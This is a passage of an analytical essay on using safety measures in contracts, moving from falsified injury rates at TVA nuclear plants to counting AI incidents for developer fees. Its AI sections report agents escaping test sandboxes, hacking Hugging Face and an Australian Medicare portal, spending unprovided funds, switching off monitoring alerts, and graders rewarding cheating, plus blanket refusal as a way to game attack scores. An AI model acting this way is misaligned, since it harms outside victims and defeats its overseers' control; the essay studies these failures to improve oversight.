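The usual American measure is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the number of recordable incidents for every 200,000 hours of work, which is about what a hundred full-time employees work in a year. An injury is generally recordable if it is work-related and needs more than first aid, such as a cut that needs stitches rather than just a plaster. Employers keep a separate figure for lost-time injuries, which make someone miss work.

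### False injury rates at three nuclear plants

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, hired Stone & Webster Construction to maintain and modify its three nuclear plants. The work included restarting a reactor at Browns Ferry, in Alabama, that had not run since 1985. TVA paid the contractor bonuses for meeting performance goals. One goal was worker safety, which TVA judged by the injury rates and total injuries at each plant, according to *Contractor falsified safety, health records in order to collect bonuses* (2012), an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN.

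Stone & Webster, a Shaw Group subsidiary, collected more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses based on false injury rates, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced To 78 Months In Prison* (2013). Walter Cardin, the safety manager, produced the rates between 2004 and 2006. In November 2012 a jury convicted him of eight counts of major fraud after hearing about more than 80 injuries that he had not properly recorded, including broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias.

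ISHN reports that when injuries put the bonuses at risk, Cardin misclassified them. He called some non-recordable, which removed them from the main rate, and others non-lost-time, which made them look less serious. He said others were unrelated to work. The U.S. Attorney's Office says he misrepresented or lied about how the injuries had happened and how bad they were.

Some employees testified that they had been refused proper medical treatment or had waited too long for it because of the fraud. Treatment beyond first aid can make an injury recordable, so a contractor can improve its safety score by giving injured people less care. The US attorney also said that workers had become more reluctant to report injuries, that some had worked through medical conditions and risked hurting themselves or others, and that employers had failed to fix hazards. He was speaking as the prosecutor, but one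 would expect these effects when managers stop recording how people get hurt.

Cardin denied misclassifying injuries on purpose and said he hadn't known that the bonuses depended on his classifications. Investigators had found emails and other papers in his desk drawers that linked the two. The judge concluded that Cardin had lied at the trial and gave him a heavier sentence for it, 78 months in prison.

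TVA first noticed discrepancies in the contractor's injury log and told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. OSHA found 84 incidents that the contractor had failed to record, according to Reliable Plant, an industry magazine, and proposed penalties of $191,700. Proving the fraud took a six-year investigation by TVA's inspector general, who obtained more than 500,000 documents and interviewed hundreds of witnesses.

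The company settled with the government for $6.2 million and repaid twice the amount of the bonuses. It also accepted a "Corporate Integrity and Monitoring Agreement", according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report*. A spokeswoman said that the company had cooperated once it realised the records were wrong and that it admitted no wrongdoing, as ENR reported in *Shaw Group To Pay $6 Million For Unit's Improper Records*.

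The bonuses came to roughly $30,000 for each improperly recorded injury, though some of those injuries may not have affected a bonus. Mislabeling an injury costs almost nothing, while preventing one may require more staff or slower work. With a gain of $2.5 million and a settlement of $6.2 million, the fraud would be profitable on average unless the chance of detection was above about 40%. This estimate leaves out prison and the loss of future contracts, which may well be stronger deterrents.

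TVA also paid for safety prizes. Contractors on the Browns Ferry restart billed it for awards that included a gift certificate for a boat, wide-screen televisions and Wal-Mart gift cards, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Construction/Modifications Lessons Learned/Best Practices* (2007). The auditors objected because the contract did not provide for the awards, not because of any effect on reporting. ENR reports that a 2007 audit questioned $895,000 of safety awards to Stone & Webster and that TVA later discontinued the awards.

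The project also paid contractors incentives for reaching milestones. The inspectors examined complaints that contractors had received these payments before the work was finished and had redone some of it afterwards. People often blamed budget and schedule pressure for the conduct under investigation. Because an injury can delay a project, a manager under this pressure would have had a reason to play injuries down even without the safety bonus.

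### Evidence on bonuses and reporting

According to ISHN, David Michaels, then head of OSHA, said the TVA bonus had led to "a systematic effort to conceal" injuries, and he blamed incentives based purely on injury rates. The conviction is strong evidence that such a bonus can have this effect. But prosecutors don't bring cases against contractors who report honestly, so the conviction doesn't show how common the effect is.

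In 2012 GAO reviewed the research and surveyed American manufacturers. It estimated that 22% of them rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries, while 14% rewarded behaviour such as suggesting safety improvements. GAO found only six studies of the effects of safety incentives. Only two of these looked at injury reporting, and both found no relationship between it and incentives. Experts and industry officials nevertheless told GAO that rewards for low rates might discourage people from reporting injuries.

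Two studies are too few to settle the question, and unreported injuries are hard to study. A researcher who sees only the employer's log can't tell whether a bonus made the work safer or led workers to report fewer injuries. Researchers have to compare the log with a source the employer doesn't control, such as hospital records or insurance claims. If a bonus cuts recorded injuries from 20 to 10 but hospitals still treat 20 injured workers, the drop comes from underreporting rather than safer work.

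Employers can have reasons to hide injuries even without a safety bonus, so a buyer who offers one may be adding to an existing motive. Before a congressional hearing in 2007, according to ProPublica, staff found government reports describing "a long history" of American railroads underreporting injuries, deaths and near misses. They also found more than 200 cases in which workers said they had been harassed after an injury. Congress strengthened protection for whistleblowers the next year, but ProPublica found many of the same problems 15 years later.

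### Low injury rates before two explosions

An honestly reported injury count can also mislead. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a distillation tower, partly because its instruments gave false readings. Flammable liquid overflowed through an old vent system into the open air and caught fire.

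The US Chemical Safety Board's final report, published in 2007, found that the refinery's low rate of personal injuries did not accurately reflect the risk of a major accident. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, similarly concluded that BP had relied on injury rates to measure process safety (the control of dangerous materials and equipment) at its American refineries, and that this had significantly hindered its understanding of the risk.

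The two kinds of safety need different work. Handrails, gloves and reminders to lift carefully reduce the falls, cuts and strains that make up most of an injury count, but do nothing to stop a tower from overflowing. Replacing a faulty level gauge makes an explosion less likely but hardly changes the number of recorded injuries, so a manager who wants a lower injury rate will buy the handrails first. In the incentive model, the injury rate puts a lot of weight on one task and almost none on the other, even if every number in the log is correct.

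The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean and hired by BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers. Managers from both companies were visiting the rig that day, partly to recognise its seven years without a lost-time injury. Hours before the explosion, the crew had misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well was not sealed. An error like that injures nobody until the well blows out, so it would not have appeared in the rig's injury record before then. The Chemical Safety Board investigated this accident too, and again criticised the emphasis on personal injuries over the risk of a catastrophe.

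Transocean's executives still received about two-thirds of the maximum safety portion of their 2010 bonuses. The company told shareholders in 2011 that, despite the deaths, 2010 had been its best year ever for safety by its own statistical measures. After public criticism, it apologised for the wording, and the executives gave the safety portion of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

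No one had to falsify anything to get this result, because the recordable rate counts a death and a stitched finger as one incident each. In a company whose staff work 40 million hours a year, eleven deaths add only 0.055 to the rate. If the company also had 20 fewer minor injuries than the year before, its rate would fall.

### How much of an injury rate is chance

Injury rates are also much noisier than they look. In an earlier version of their paper, Hallowell and colleagues analysed 17 years of data and concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. They argue that using the recordable injury rate to compare companies, projects or teams is statistically invalid in nearly every practical circumstance.

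TVA expected the modifications for the Browns Ferry restart to take 12 million hours over five years, or 2.4 million a year. On a job of that size, a contractor with a true rate of 1.0 recordable injury per 200,000 hours would average 12 injuries a year. If injuries occur independently, it would have between 6 and 18 in about 94% of years, so its measured rate could be 0.5 one year and 1.5 the next without any change in how safely it works.

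Suppose the contractor earns a bonus if its rate is 0.8 or lower, which allows nine injuries. This table gives its chance of earning the bonus:

| What the contractor does | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 24% |
| Makes the work 20% safer | 51% |
| Relabels up to three injuries | 58% |

Relabelling three injuries is worth slightly more to the contractor than preventing a fifth of all injuries, and it costs far less. Noise in the injury count adds to the incentive to relabel, because a contractor that has made the work safer will still miss the bonus about half the time. Its managers may then feel that they deserve the money and shouldn't lose it over one doubtful injury.

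ENR reports that, according to Hallowell and his co-authors, a company needs at least 300 million hours of work before it can state its injury rate to even one meaningful decimal place. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. At a true rate of 1.0, 300 million hours produce about 1,500 injuries, and the measured rate will usually fall between 0.95 and 1.05. Since 150,000 full-time employees would take a year to work that many hours, few contracts will be large enough.

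The warning against comparisons is a little too broad. On a job of 2.4 million hours, a contractor with a true rate of 5 would have about 60 injuries in a year, and one with a rate of 1 would have about 12. Chance would almost never hide a difference that large, and a buyer would be right to ask about it. The warning is much more persuasive for the small differences that usually decide a bonus.

### Counting injuries or counting catastrophes

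More data would remove the noise but not the distortion. Hallowell and colleagues found no discernible association between the recordable rate and fatalities. This contradicts the popular theory that preventing small injuries also prevents most deaths.

A missing correlation does not prove that the actions are unrelated, for the reasons Gibbons gives about correlations in general. Companies may also have been under pressure to report low rates throughout the period, which would weaken any link that once existed. But the finding agrees with what investigators saw at Texas City, and it removes the main reason for treating minor injuries as a substitute for major ones.

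Counting only catastrophes would avoid the distortion, because a contractor can't improve that count by adding handrails, and an explosion is much harder to relabel than a sprained back. But the count is almost always zero. If one plant averages a major accident every 100 years and another averages one every 200, telling them apart fairly reliably would take about 2,000 years of operation at each, with 20 accidents expected at the first and 10 at the second. A regulator could get that much data by watching 100 similar plants for 20 years, but a buyer with one contractor and a five-year contract could not.

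Adding the two counts does not help. If a site has 12 minor injuries in a typical year and one catastrophe in a century, the minor injuries determine nearly all of the total. Giving the catastrophe a thousand times as much weight would bring the measure closer to true value, but the contractor's pay would then depend on an event that will probably not happen during the contract.

CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR*, a page by a construction safety research group at the University of Colorado, lists later papers in which Hallowell and his colleagues look for a measure in between. In one, they propose an indicator based on injury severity. In another, they propose checking whether a site has controls for its high-energy hazards, the ones with enough force to kill. If inspectors find 40 such hazards and 30 have adequate controls, the site scores 75%. A buyer can get this score every month without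 waiting for a death, and a contractor can raise it by installing a missing guard or barrier. The contractor could also raise the score by steering inspectors towards the 30 hazards it has already dealt with, so the buyer would have to choose where they look.

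## AI incident counts as a basis for fees

Like an injury count, an AI incident count can include failures that no test anticipated, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But developers disclosed many of the 2026 incidents months late, and a fee that fell with each report would have given them a reason to wait longer.

For an event to add one to the count, it has to happen, somebody has to detect it, somebody has to decide that it qualifies as an incident, and somebody has to report it. If λ is the average number of serious events a year, d the share that anyone detects, k the share of those classed as incidents, and r the share of those reported, the average count is

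λ × d × k × r

Suppose a system causes two serious incidents a year and d, k and r are each 80%. The average count is 1.02 a year. A system that causes one serious incident a year has nearly the same average count, 1, if its developer finds and reports everything. The buyer wants to pay for a low λ, but a fee based on the count would pay the developer just as much for a low d, k or r.

Classification can matter even when nobody is trying to game it. In early July 2026, OpenAI's agents found ways to reach the internet during cybersecurity evaluations and shared them on a message board they had improvised. According to OpenAI, this had caused an outage on an internal server by 4 July, and the company opened a security incident the next day. Its security team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and the evaluations resumed. Later that month, OpenAI's agents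 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had treated misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, "largely as a research question". The same event could therefore appear in an outage log, a security log or a research paper, and a contract that counted entries in only one of them might miss it.

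### What the law counts

A contract could borrow its definition of an incident from one of three laws.

- The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly causes one of several harms. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, these are a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. When the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident. The limit is 10 days if it may have killed someone, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to another law firm, Latham & Watkins. The first report may be incomplete.
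- California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a death or injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model or by unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers have 15 days from discovery to report, and less if there is an imminent risk of death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025).
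- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers planned to align most of its language with California's. But Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that developers must also report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only when one definitely has.

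New York's wording makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by continuing to investigate, but it doesn't require the developer to look for incidents. Under all three laws, the reporting period begins when the developer learns or suspects that an incident has happened, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report any.

The thresholds are also too high for most of what happened in 2026. The EU rule applies to high-risk systems on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*, so it probably wouldn't cover an unreleased model that breaks into a network during a test. California's law does cover internal use of a model, which each report must disclose, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. But its catastrophic-risk threshold is fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower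 Protections in SB 53*. A developer whose models had made a dozen break-ins without hurting anyone could report zero critical safety incidents, unless the deception clause applied.

A high reporting threshold makes sense in a law that applies to every large developer, because officials would struggle to investigate thousands of minor reports. But it would capture too few events for the count to be very informative in a fee formula. A lower threshold would capture more events, but also more borderline cases for the developer to dispute.

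A buyer can't easily check a developer's incident count against the official reports, because California exempts them from public-records requests. The reports go to legislators and the governor, and may omit whatever the companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The state will start publishing summaries in 2027. Officials may share reports with the federal government, which would help a federal buyer but not a foreign one.

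### What public databases can count

Public databases have lower thresholds, but they can count only what becomes public. The OECD's monitor sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The AI-generated explanation in one entry, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), labels OpenAI's warning about its own coming models a hazard. Under a contract that charged for hazards as well as incidents, OpenAI would therefore have paid for issuing the warning.

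METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws mostly on what developers publish. It includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, 13 of them involving a single model, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more anonymously. A buyer who ranked developers by these counts would rate Anthropic seven times as dangerous as OpenAI, though the main difference may be how much each chose to publish. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

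A buyer could use these collections to learn what kinds of failure occur and to decide what a contract should cover. Calculating an incident rate also requires some measure of how much people use each system. Suppose one system has 20 known incidents and ten million users, and another has five known incidents and 100,000 users. The second has fewer incidents but 25 times as many per user.

### One incident a year or two

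Even a perfect count would be very noisy. Suppose serious incidents occur independently, at an average of two a year. The chance of an incident-free year is e⁻², or 13.5%. If the developer halves the risk, to an average of one incident a year, that chance rises to e⁻¹, or 36.8%. The safer developer would still have at least one incident in about 63% of years.

If a contract paid $10 million for each incident-free year, the average payment would be about $1.4 million a year at the higher rate and $3.7 million at the lower one. Halving the risk would therefore earn the developer about $2.3 million more a year on average, but the payment in any given year would depend largely on chance. The buyer would also learn little from one year without an incident. If it initially thought the two rates equally likely, its confidence in the lower rate would rise only to about 73%.

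Over T years, the two counts average 2T and T, with standard deviations of √(2T) and √T. The gap between the averages grows faster than the random variation, so a long enough record will separate them. A normal approximation gives about nine years for a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real difference. This rises to about ten years if the buyer presumes the higher rate and the developer must prove that it is safer, and falls to about eight if the buyer presumes the lower rate.

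Nine years is far longer than a frontier model stays in use. A developer would replace its models many times before the record was long enough, so the count would mix incidents from models with very different risks.

Real incidents also come in clusters, which adds to the noise. A single flaw in a test environment can let many agents escape. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, describes the Hugging Face attack as the coordinated work of hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. A contract could count that as one incident or as hundreds.

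OpenAI's own numbers vary just as widely. By mid-October 2026, its public disclosure page listed 19 incidents. The company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These numbers needn't contradict one another, because one incident can affect several organisations and the company publishes only some of its incidents. But at $1 million per incident, a fee based on the alleged losses of control would be more than $60 million higher than one based on the disclosure page.

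### Looking for fewer incidents

Suppose the developer leaves the risk at two incidents a year but detects only half of them, missing the rest at random. It will find an average of one a year and have a 36.8% chance of finding none in a given year, the same as if it had halved the risk. The counts follow the same distribution in both cases, so no statistical test of them could distinguish the two, however many years of data were available.

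Searching for incidents is expensive, so a developer also saves money by searching less. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of records for other misconduct by its models. The company says the review uses around 7,000 dedicated graphics processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If a contract also cut the fee by $1 million per incident, a developer whose search found 80 incidents would lose $80 million on top of the cost of searching, so its most profitable response would be to end the search.

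Missing an incident can also make later ones more likely. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after bypassing its access controls. The automated grader for the task did not consistently treat this as a problem and marked some of the responses correct. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist, suspects that graders rewarded cheating in the same way during earlier training and that this helped cause the Hugging Face attack. He argues that when a scoring program fails to detect successful cheating, the model learns to cheat again.

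Suppose a developer that detects every incident starts detecting only half of them, and this raises the true rate from two incidents a year to three. The developer would detect 1.5 a year on average, and its chance of recording no incidents in a year would rise from 13.5% to 22%. Its expected fee would go up even though its system caused 50% more incidents.

OpenAI started its expensive review without a contract fee to reward it, so developers clearly have other reasons to look for incidents. They need to repair their systems, and a company that hides an incident risks a worse scandal later. But developers already have legal reasons not to look. The figure of 80 losses of control now appears in a lawsuit that asks a judge to make OpenAI give up profits. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the company's reply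 that it has made an extensive and transparent effort and that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. Whoever is right, other developers will have seen that a thorough count can be used against a company in court.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The dates of several 2026 incidents show how long each step can take. Where the table says "by", the developer may have known earlier.

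| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into outside networks | From April | By July | July |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | By September | September, after a press report |
| OpenAI's agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September (agency), 24 September (public) |
| OpenAI's model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers hadn't provided | 26 June | September | October |
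| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July | About 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI's automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October |

Meta also disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation during a security evaluation, which it blamed on a misconfiguration, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* also lists Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, among the companies that reported incidents months after they happened.

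Late disclosure even obscures which incident came first. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, says people consider the Gemini case in May the first in which an AI left a test environment on its own and entered real systems. However, Anthropic's breaches go back to April.

The Medicare case is the best documented. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent found a way into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages released in November to reconstruct what followed. During a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to email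 the agency. If California's 15-day limit had applied, it would have shortened only the second delay.

OpenAI attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This is a reasonable explanation, since an early report can be wrong. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. But if reporting an incident costs a developer money, the developer can always justify a delay by saying it has more facts to validate.

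Buyers can be slow too. OpenAI's email about the breach went to a public inbox for security tips, and nobody at Services Australia read it for almost 36 hours. A minister told the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The government's assessments of the breach also differed widely. The agency classed it as low impact, while the deputy prime minister later called it "utterly unacceptable".

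The agency's security chief also wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. He may, sensibly, have wanted time to repair the portal. Still, officials have some reason to want a low count if an incident would embarrass them, as the managers at San Francisco's airport did with their covert tests.

In September OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for publishing cases of model misalignment, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have been classed as complex, The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI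 behavior* (2026) reports. Serious cases do take longer to investigate, but a contract that used these categories would give the developer the most freedom over when to publish the incidents that matter most.

Fees cover fixed periods, but incidents can be reported after the period in which they happened. Most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's page happened in May or June. A fee calculation for a contract year ending on 30 June would have missed almost all of them if it counted only incidents reported by then. Counting incidents by the date they happened would fix this, but the buyer would then have to keep recalculating the fee for months or years as old incidents were reported.

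### Better reporting, higher counts

OpenAI published six incident reports in September and had 19 on its page a month later. The company had looked harder and published more, and most of the events were older, so the increase probably does not reflect an equal rise in danger from its models. Hospitals and airlines have seen for decades that counts rise when organizations look for and report more incidents.

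*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) examined drug errors in eight hospital units. Edmondson expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership and working relationships had higher rates of detected errors. She attributed this to their staff being more willing to talk about mistakes. A researcher who didn't know the error rates then observed and interviewed the teams, and the units he found more open tended to have more detected errors. The sample was small, and the study couldn't establish how many errors occurred. But it shows that a hospital that paid for low error counts could have rewarded its worst-run units.

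Reviewing patients' records gives a better idea of how much voluntary reports leave out. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) compares methods of detecting harm caused by treatment among 795 patients at three American hospitals. Together, the methods found 393 harmful events. Trained reviewers who searched the patients' records found 354 of them, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four.

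If another hospital with the same amount of harm encouraged its staff to report 10% of events, its count would be about 39, and it would look about ten times as dangerous as a hospital that reported four. When only 1% of events are reported, better reporting can also easily hide a real improvement in safety. If the second hospital also halved its harm, its count would still be about five times as high as the first hospital's.

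Aviation regulators waive some penalties to encourage people to report mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and other aviation staff have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

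Aviation safety reports rose from hundreds a month in the early years to several thousand, while flying on American airlines became much safer. More flights and easier online forms explain part of the rise, so the counts don't isolate the effect of protecting people who report. But a count can rise for decades as the activity becomes safer. A contract that cut an airline's fee for every report would have penalised the airline for reporting.

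Outsiders can also check incident counts at hospitals and airlines by examining patients' charts and flight recorders. A government buyer would need the AI developer's logs to do this, and if the developer decides which logs to keep, it also controls what a later review can find. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. OpenAI, after its very large review, had found at least five affected websites. Anthropic's agents may well have behaved better, but a buyer couldn't be confident of that without knowing how thoroughly each company had searched.

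### Harms that outsiders notice

A developer can't hide every incident by failing to look for it. If its system kills someone, shuts down a power station or drains a bank account, people outside the company will probably notice and complain. A contract could therefore count only severe harms to outsiders.

The Hugging Face attack supports this idea. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. Apart from the October grader case, this is the fastest disclosure in the table, and the one case in which the victim noticed first.

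Other outsiders can also expose incidents. Outside researchers exposed agents filling a German wiki, and OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into either category. California's SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that it doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation.

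The argument works best when the harm is large, sudden and obviously linked to a particular AI system. It is weaker when the harm is spread thinly, such as when thousands of people each receive slightly wrong medical advice. It fails when a victim notices the harm but can't tell whose system caused it. For example, someone who finds money missing from a cryptocurrency wallet would probably suspect a human thief.

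A victim can also fail to notice a break-in. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister said the government would examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach. A national government is better equipped than most victims, so small companies would probably miss more break-ins.

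Counting only harms that are hard to hide also makes the count noisy again. If one in ten serious incidents causes such harm, a system with two serious incidents a year will average one counted incident every five years. The chance of no counted incidents during a five-year contract is then 36.8%, and halving the risk raises it only to 60.7%. Telling the two rates apart would take about 90 years of data.

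Such a count would also leave out incidents that harm nobody outside the laboratory, although some of these are the best warnings of a loss of control. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. According to the Associated Press, it also says OpenAI discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. No outside victim would have reported either of these, and an agent that can switch off monitoring can lower the incident count by itself.

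## Contract terms that reduce distortion

A developer can improve any of the three AI measures without making its system safer, often at little cost. A buyer can't make this impossible, but the contract can make it less profitable.

### A lower fee rate

The best fee rate falls as a measure becomes more distorted, and a buyer who is unsure about the distortion should err on the low side. If the best rate yields a surplus of 100 in the earlier model, half that rate yields 75, and three times that rate produces a loss of 300.

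Thiele gives another reason to keep bonuses small. A contractor with no money to pay penalties also can't pay the buyer a fixed sum for the chance to earn a bonus, so the buyer bears the full cost of the bonus. The best bonus for the buyer is then half what it would otherwise be.

A low fee rate limits the damage from gaming, but it may not improve safety. In the invented red-team contract, training against last year's attacks costs $200,000 and a general defence costs $5 million, and either brings the attack success rate six points below the target. The training is profitable only if the fee is above about $33,000 a point, and the general defence only if it is above about $833,000 a point. Any rate low enough to discourage the training is therefore far too low to pay for the general defence.

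A lower rate is therefore most useful when the buyer has already made gaming difficult, for example by using new attackers each year. The best rate for a capability score is probably zero, because the buyer doesn't know whether to reward a higher or lower score. The best rate for a raw incident count is also close to zero, because the developer can lower the count by looking less hard for incidents. A developer can also undo the effect of a low rate by negotiating for a threshold.

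### What a flat fee leaves in place

A developer still has a reason to care about its scores when the fee rate is zero. Kaarbøe and Olsen study a contractor who works for two periods and whose talent nobody knows at first. Good results in the first period raise everyone's estimate of that talent, which raises the contractor's later pay. The contractor's effort on a distorted measure therefore depends on the fee rate plus the reputational value of each unit of the measure.

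The measure in the earlier example responds at 0.6 to safety work and 0.8 to gaming. If reputation is worth 0.3 per unit of the measure, the developer does 0.18 units of safety work and 0.24 units of gaming under a flat fee. The best total incentive is 0.6, so the buyer could usefully add another 0.3. But if reputation is worth 0.9, the best fee rate is −0.3, and the buyer should pay slightly less for a better score. Few buyers would sign such a contract, but a buyer who ignores reputation could easily add a bonus to a score that the market already rewards too much. These results assume that the developer is indifferent to risk and that its reputation depends only on the measure.

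These other rewards can be large. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) cites decades of research finding that incentive fees did not make contractors control costs, partly because winning future contracts can matter more to them than extra profit. An AI developer also cares about customers and permission to deploy, and both can depend on its scores regardless of the contract's terms.

The buyer controls one of these rewards, the next contract. If the buyer gives it to whichever developer seems most able overall, developers will work on anything that makes them look able. Kaarbøe and Olsen show that an organisation can do better by committing to promote people only on verifiable results, even though it will sometimes promote the wrong person. Likewise, a buyer could announce in advance which results will count towards the next contract, and leave out capability scores.

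### Measures that offset one another

A second measure can cancel the distortion in the first. Suppose a developer can build a real defence, which creates one unit of true value per unit of work, or make its system refuse more requests of every kind, which creates no value on balance. Each unit of work on defence raises the share of attacks resisted by 0.6, and each unit on blanket refusal raises it by 0.8. Each unit on blanket refusal also lowers the share of harmless requests answered by 0.8, while defence doesn't affect that share. A fee that weights the two shares equally therefore rises with defence and doesn't change with blanket refusal.

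For the combined fee to reward only defence, the rates b₁ and b₂ must satisfy

0.6b₁ = 1 and 0.8b₁ − 0.8b₂ = 0

so both are about 1.67. With no noise, the results are:

| Basis for the fee | Defence | Blanket refusal | Share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks resisted | 0.36 | 0.48 | 36% |
| Harmless requests answered | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Both, at a rate of 1.67 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A buyer who judged each measure separately would have rejected the second one because it has no value by itself, even though adding it to the first nearly triples the surplus.

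*Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) shows that some combination of fee rates achieves the first best if the contractor is risk-neutral and the set of measures is balanced. A set is balanced if no action can change one measure without also changing another measure or true value. A buyer can test for balance by looking for an action that would raise one score without changing any other score or true value. One such action is wording harmful answers so that the automated judge misreads them. If each unit of such wording raised the first score by 0.5, the best combination of the two measures would achieve only about 59% of the first best. The buyer would need a third measure, such as a human check of the answers the judge passed.

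Noise makes the combination less attractive, because the developer bears the chance variation in both measures. If rσ² is 0.1 for each measure and the errors are independent, the best rates fall to about 1.10 for attacks resisted and 0.95 for harmless requests answered, so the developer does a little blanket refusal. The contract achieves 66% of the first best, compared with 33% for attacks resisted alone. *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* shows more generally that enough informative measures can remove distortion, but that removing all of it is best only if the same combination also gives the most precise evaluation.

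No choice of weights can reward a task that affects none of the measures. Suppose the developer could also look for failures that happen without an attacker, and this work is as valuable as defence. The first-best surplus doubles, but the contract's surplus stays the same because the new task earns no fee, so the contract now achieves only 50% of the first best. Budde shows that no formula can achieve the first best when a balanced set needs every one of its measures and a court can't verify one of them.

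Combining measures probably helps most with attack success rates, because a test of harmless requests is cheap to run and responds strongly to over-refusal. The developer can game that test too, by training its system to answer the specific requests in it, so the buyer has to keep writing new ones. Capability scores need to be combined with a measure that responds to under-elicitation, which only a good outside test would provide.

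### Uncertain weights and secret questions

A developer finds it harder to prepare for a measure it can't predict. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham recommended not telling civil service candidates which parts of the syllabus an examination would cover, so that they would study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when such secrecy is worthwhile.

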